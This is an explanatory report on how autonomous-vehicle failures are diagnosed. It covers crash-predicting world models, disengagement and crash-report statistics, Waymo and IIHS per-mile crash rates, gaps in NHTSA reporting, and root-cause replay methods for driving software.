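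The Wisconsin team then trained a similar kind of model on a mixture of ordinary drives and real crash videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. The model generated a collision in 86% of the crash scenes. It also generated one in 8% of ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection, but in no more than 1% of clips from a standard set of driving recordings. Even at 1%, a car that checked once a second and braked for every predicted collision would brake needlessly about every 100 seconds.

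In another test, a person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed the road on a cart. Afterwards, each model's videos were used to choose between braking and driving on at 60 moments from the trials, half of them before the dummy started to cross.

| Videos from | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| The model trained on crashes | 90% | 100% |

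The crash-trained model's three mistakes were all decisions to brake slightly too early. It had never trained on images from this van, and some of the trials took place in snow.

This result partly supports both sides. Vista and GEM produced realistic video but could not predict an obvious crash, so realistic video is not evidence of a good world model. But the Wisconsin team fixed much of the problem by using different data and changing the training, without a new theory of intelligence. The team hasn't shown whether the model would predict a kind of accident missing from the crash videos, such as a car floating away in a flood.

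A simulator that handled every action correctly could still give the wrong answer about a particular crash. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recorded drive in which a red car comes out of a side street. An investigator wants to know what would have happened if the recording car had accelerated. The usual method gives the simulator the new action and the video from before the red car appeared, but nothing in that video reveals that the red car is coming.

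The usual method therefore estimates the first of these probabilities, when the investigator needs the second:

P(outcome | earlier video, new action)

P(outcome under new action | earlier video, what actually happened)

If a car comes out of that side street in 5% of similar situations, the usual method would include the red car in about one video in 20. A correct answer would include it in every video.

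Zhang and colleagues tested this in CARLA, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action and record the true outcome. Two existing models often failed to preserve the event that mattered. Both did much better, without retraining, when the researchers copied what the recording had captured into the new camera view and let the model fill in only the rest. At least part of the failure therefore came from missing evidence rather than a lack of understanding. The method works only for about a second because it assumes that other drivers don't react to the changed action.

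### Missed objects and bad choices

Planning researchers sometimes publish examples of their own models' failures, which can separate an object the model missed from a poor choice between paths. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, built a planner that generates 60 possible paths and uses a second network to select one. It scored 92.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a test that simulates four seconds of driving from recorded scenes. They describe four failures:

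- The planned path hit a vehicle that became visible only partway through and that perception had missed.
- The car followed the vehicle in front too closely.
- The car drifted near the edge of the road.
- Most of the 60 paths were acceptable, but the second network selected an unsafe one.

The first failure looks like a perception error, but it was a sensing limit if the vehicle was hidden when the model made its plan. The last is clearly a selection error, because the planner had already produced better paths. Li and colleagues think selection is the easier problem to improve. Four chosen examples can't show how common each kind of failure is.

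A planner can choose a bad path because it predicts the path's results wrongly or because it gives those results the wrong weights. When Li and colleagues tripled the weight on keeping a safe time gap, the score for that gap rose from 96.0 to 97.1 and the score for progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0. Ranking rules in a deployed car involves the same kind of trade-off.

The Wisconsin team tested its simulator on 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners had proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Choosing between the paths with Vista's videos scored 0.637, choosing with the crash-trained model's videos scored 0.783, and a perfect choice would have scored 0.959. Better predictions therefore closed almost half of the gap between Vista and a perfect choice, without any change to the proposed paths.

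Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, automated the next step, repairing the failures. Their system, developed at Westlake University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, uses a vision-language model to classify each failure by its cause, such as a problem with perception, prediction or planning. It then generates videos of similar scenes and retrains the planner on them. This corrected 62.5% of failures on a public dataset and 49.8% on Li Auto's own, more difficult one.

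One planner's collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19% on recordings not used in training, so the repairs helped in scenes other than those that had prompted them. Developers count on this kind of general learning, which Marcus doubts. But half of the failures on the company's data remained, even though the system had generated training material specifically for them. The improvement also doesn't prove that the system had diagnosed the causes correctly, because extra videos of difficult scenes might help even if the diagnosis was wrong.

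### From research models to cars on the road

None of these experiments tested the complete software of a driverless taxi. The models in CausalDriveBench, for example, receive camera images twice a second, while a Waymo also has lidar, radar and a detailed map. Waymo's separate validation layer might reject a dangerous path regardless of why the software proposed it. Roelofs and colleagues recommended this kind of combination because they thought learned forecasts might not be reliable enough on their own.

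Companies did take part in some of the research. Waymo staff helped design the deletion test, Li Auto tried its repair system on its own planner, and NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving data that it hasn't released. The companies could run the same tests on their current software, but they have published little that would let outsiders compare the results.

The shortage of crashes in training data is probably the finding most likely to carry over. The better a company's cars drive, the fewer examples it collects of what happens when a car drives badly. It can generate dangerous scenes in a simulator, as Waymo does, but a simulator trained mainly on safe drives may fail to show crashes that would really happen.

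## What collections of crash and disengagement reports can show

Regulators hold thousands of reports about self-driving cars running their complete software on real roads, conditions that the laboratory experiments did not test. Most of these reports are short, and the company whose car failed usually writes them, so counting the causes they give may not show which cause is most common.

### Why test drivers take over

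California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, covers the reports for 2022 and 2023. It assigns each description of a disengagement to one of six parts of the driving system or to outside factors.

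| Category | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 30% | 24% |
| Planning | 30% | 9% | 21% |
| Perception | 21% | 12% | 17% |
| System (hardware and software faults) | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Control | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Localisation | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Outside factors | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Prediction errors are the most common problem in the collection, almost entirely because of Apple. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and prediction errors made up 25% and then 60% of its reports. It reported roughly 3,400 of the 3,500 prediction errors in the whole collection. Without Apple, prediction would account for only about 2% of reports. At Motional, at least 90% of reports concerned system faults, and at Waymo more than half concerned control.

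These differences may reflect how companies report as much as how their cars perform. California doesn't give companies a standard list of causes, and some companies changed the prompts they gave their test drivers between the two years. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over, and leaves out the cases that would have been harmless. There were only 4% as many distinct descriptions as reports, so each description appeared in about 27 reports on average.

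Humans initiated 86% of the disengagements, some purely as a precaution. A precautionary disengagement shows that the driver was worried, but not that the car would have crashed.

Khan and colleagues warn that their categories generally describe functional insufficiencies, not root causes. For example, a car may wrongly predict a cyclist's path because a van hides the cyclist, the bicycle is an unusual type, a programmer left out a possible goal, or the software can't infer what the cyclist wants. All four failures would go into the same row of the table. Construction zones count as an outside factor, so if a car drove into a closed lane, the error might not be recorded as a failure of any part of the driving system.

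An earlier study of California's 2021 reports, which Khan and colleagues summarise, attributed half of the insufficiencies to the "world model" and only 6% to traffic rules. The "world model" category included missed objects, wrong maps and wrong predicted paths, whatever their cause, so its share can't be taken as support for LeCun, who uses the term in a different sense.

AI can sort reports faster, but it can't add missing information. When Khan and colleagues had a language model classify the 2023 reports, its labels matched theirs for 95% of all reports but only 78% of the distinct descriptions. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) had AI models explain failures from video. The models' explanations matched the experts' for 76% of simulated kitchen-robot failures and 57% of real ones. The researchers also grouped dashcam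 videos of car crashes by cause, but had no expert labels to check those groups against.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, studied crashes instead of disengagements. They collected 1,099 accidents involving cars with an ADS, 1,001 involving cars with driver assistance and about 35,000 involving ordinary cars. They then matched ADS accidents with similar accidents involving human-driven cars and calculated an odds ratio for each accident feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more typical of ADS accidents.

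| Feature of the accident | Odds ratio, ADS compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 |
| Turning | 1.98 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 |
| Rain | 0.34 |
| Side-on collision | 0.17 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the top row as a risk of an accident at dawn or dusk that is 5.25 times as high for an ADS as for a human driver. The method can't establish that, because it compares crashes with other crashes and not with miles driven. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes by day and 10 at dusk, while robotaxis that drive the same distances have 10 by day and 5 at dusk. The odds ratio is

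(5 ÷ 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 100) = 5

but the robotaxis crash only half as often at dusk as people do. They look bad at dusk because they are so much better by day.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. Before matching, 3.5% of the accidents with automation happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of those with human drivers. Even if all of those automated dawn and dusk accidents had involved an ADS, the odds ratio would have been only about 1.4. Most of the 5.25 odds ratio must therefore come from the matching and statistical adjustments.

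The study has no data on causes, so its numbers don't favor any of the explanations Abdel-Aty and Ding offer. They suggest that changing light may confuse the sensors, which would be a sensing limit. For crashes while turning, the possible causes they list include the sensors' limited coverage, preset rules that don't cover every situation, poor situational awareness, and excessive caution that leads other drivers to hit the car.

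### Crash rates per mile

A newer study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, does use mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the crash reports that NHTSA has required from companies since 2021. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that 159 of the 736 relevant crashes (22%) would have been reported, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

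Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. It counts crashes by outcome, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, so it depends less on judgements about which crashes the police would hear about. Both comparisons leave out freeways.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
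| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two comparisons agree well on injuries, but they use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo weights its figure toward the districts where its cars drive most, and busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This allowance matters much less than the choice of streets, since without it Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%,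 rather than 82%.

Critics object that the average driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the point in its title. Teoh and colleagues agree that a car isn't "safe" just because it does better than a group that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. By Waymo's figures, though, careful drivers would do better than its cars only if they caused injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate.

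Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This is a benefit of a kind for passengers and other road users, but it doesn't come from better driving.

The IIHS data contain no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than the human rate. At the human rate, we would expect about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, and the chance of none would be about a third.

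IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The evidence supports him, but it covers only Waymo's cars on the streets the company has chosen, so it doesn't show how Tesla's or Zoox's cars compare.

### The same crash rate from different faults

A crash rate adds failures together without recording where they came from. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, model this with road hazards that appear at random. The car may overlook a hazard, detect it late, or detect it in time and still respond badly. In a simplified version, let h be the number of hazards per million miles, m the chance of missing one, and w the chance of a wrong response to one the car has detected:

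crashes per million miles = h × [m + (1 − m) × w]

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 hazards per million miles. If it misses 0.067% of them and responds correctly to the rest, it has 0.67 crashes per million miles, the same as Waymo's rate for injury crashes. It has the same rate if it detects every hazard but responds wrongly to 0.067% of them, whether because of a rule gap, an unfamiliar situation or missing understanding. Waymo's low rate is compatible with any of the four causes. It shows that the failures are infrequent or that they seldom hurt anyone.

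Some errors never show up in a crash rate. In Popov and colleagues' model, a hazard can disappear before the car reaches it, for example because the vehicle ahead speeds up again. Waymo's known entries into closed freeway lanes caused no collisions, and both comparisons would have left them out anyway because they exclude freeways. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, add that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger without the car hitting anything.

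We can learn little about the software from most of the crashes that count, because another driver was mainly responsible. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. Ten crashes are too few to rank the causes. If investigators blamed prediction for four of them, prediction's true share of such crashes could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

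Critics worry that Waymo's cars lack common sense. If they do, the rates show that this has not made them more dangerous than the average driver on the streets where they work. It might still do so elsewhere, or in situations so rare that 271 million miles include few of them.

### What companies leave out

According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA lets companies withhold three fields of a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the description of the crash. These are among the most useful fields for finding a cause. Without the first two, outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after a repair, or whether the car should have been driving there. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted nearly all the descriptions at least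 in part, and some completely.

The rules about what counts as a reportable crash have changed too. At first companies had to report almost any contact, but since June 2025 the thresholds have been closer to those for human drivers. If the new rules had left only the crashes that IIHS considered police-reportable, the count would have dropped from 736 to 159 without any change in driving. The share of crashes that happened while reversing would have fallen from 13% to 4%, and the share in which one vehicle hit another squarely in the side would have risen from 5% to 16%. Anyone comparing the years might have wrongly concluded that the software had become better at reversing and worse at crossing junctions.

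Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that a crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because the car needed towing. It must also have involved a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user being hit.

The reports also contain duplicates. NHTSA cautions that several companies may report the same crash and give different details. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents by hand, and they call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA has asked for approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years.

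No national rule requires companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so the comparisons cover only Waymo. Insurers also want data on repair costs and the causes of crashes. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still lacks credible data on both.

Recall filings contain more explanation, but in them manufacturers diagnose their own failures. Waymo left the cause field blank in its filings on school buses (25E084), flooded roads (26E026) and closed freeway lanes (26E035), so a researcher counting causes in these filings would have to rely on the defect descriptions, which give Waymo's own opinions.

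### Bugs and the people who judge them

Open-source software avoids the problem of secrecy, because anyone can read the code and its repairs. Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, into 13 root causes. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) summarises that study and one by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robot systems. Timperley's team found that a failure often involves several components even when engineers repair it in a single file. The location of a repair therefore does not reliably show everything that caused the failure.

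Bug counts also capture some of the four causes better than others. A missing rule is easy to record as a bug, because an engineer can add it. Fog that blinds a camera isn't a coding error, and neither is a network's failure to learn what deep water does to a car. One would therefore expect coding errors to make up a large share of a bug collection even if sensing limits and missing understanding caused most of the serious failures on the road.

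Seegers and colleagues tried to diagnose individual failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. They gave a team of AI agents the original problem report, a recording from the truck and the source code from before the repair. Several agents worked separately, using different methods. If the person who reported the problem suspected a cause, only one agent received that suggestion, so that a wrong guess wouldn't mislead the others.

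In 10 of 12 incidents, one of the team's top three explanations pointed to the file that engineers later repaired. A single agent's explanations did so in 8. But when two human experts compared the explanations with the known repair, one accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in only 4, so they disagreed on at least 5 of the 12.

Twelve incidents from one company are a small sample, but these experts had far more information than readers of public crash reports do, and they still often disagreed about whether an explanation was right. That is a reason to distrust precise percentages in any table of causes, including the one for California.

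### Replaying a failure with one part corrected

Rerunning a failure gives stronger evidence than reading about it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, developed a method for doing this with Autoware's perception software, which passes data through about ten modules. It works roughly like this:

1. Record what every module produces during the failure.
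2. Mark each module that missed an object, invented one, mislabelled one or got its position, size or speed wrong.
3. Replace a suspect module's output with the correct one and run the software again.
4. Repeat with other modules and combinations until the failure disappears.

The reruns matter because a module may only be passing on an error from another module. If the tracker puts a cyclist in the wrong place because the lidar module did, correcting the lidar module's output will also correct the tracker's.

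On faults that Autoware users had reported, the method had an average F1 score of about 95%. This score falls when a method misses a faulty module or flags a working one. On faults that the researchers had planted, it found about 90%. They also tried it on a real test vehicle, taking the correct outputs from recorded logs.

When several faults combine to cause a failure, the method could miss some of them if its search stopped at the first successful correction. Wang and colleagues assume that each fault would have caused the failure on its own, and they say they found no faults in Autoware that did harm only in combination. But several of the best-known failures on the road, including Waymo's pole crash and the Cruise dragging, had combined causes.

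It also covers only perception. Engineers could extend the idea to the rest of the driving system by making one replacement per rerun:

| What the engineers replace | What it suggests if the failure disappears |
|---|---|
| The sensor data, with a simulated clear view | A sensing limit contributed |
| The list of objects, with a correct list | Missing sensor data or a perception error contributed |
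| The predicted paths, with correct ones | A prediction error contributed, or something earlier that misled it |
| The priority of one rule | A rule gap contributed |

The table has no row for missing understanding because no single output contains it. The best sign of it would be that replacing the system's predictions with correct ones prevents many failures in scenes that have little in common. An end-to-end model may have few intermediate outputs to replace in this way.

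Other tools change physical conditions as well as program settings. One of them, ROCAS, does this by rerunning a simulated accident many times, as Seegers and colleagues describe it. It needs a scene that a simulator can reproduce. Many real incidents have no such scene available, which is why the Volvo study used only recordings.

### The data a regulator would need

Teoh and colleagues recommend reporting monthly mileage for each location, one clear record per crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and whether remote staff were driving the car or only advising it. Researchers could then quickly calculate crash rates for every company, but they would need more information to tell the causes apart.

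| Data | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Sensor recordings from before the failure | Sensing limits from errors in the software |
| Detected objects and predicted paths | Perception errors from prediction errors |
| The options the planner considered and how it scored them | A wrongly ranked rule from a danger the car never recognised |
| Questions to remote staff and their answers | Software errors from human ones |
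| How often the fleet met the same situation and coped | A rare situation from a common one that the cars handle badly |
| Software version, and tests of each repair in new situations | A narrow fault from missing understanding |

Companies already hold much of this information, and NHTSA can demand it in an investigation, as it did when it asked Waymo how often its cars encounter school buses. The reports would have to include serious traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes, because otherwise a car that drives past a stopped school bus would be counted only if it hit someone.

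A regulator could replay a random sample of about 100 failures, rather than all of them, and estimate the share in which a given cause played a part to within about 10 percentage points. The sample would have to be random because the failures that reach the news are the strangest or most harmful ones. At least two teams should classify each failure without seeing each other's answers, since the two experts on the mining trucks disagreed so often. None of the teams should work for the company that built the car.
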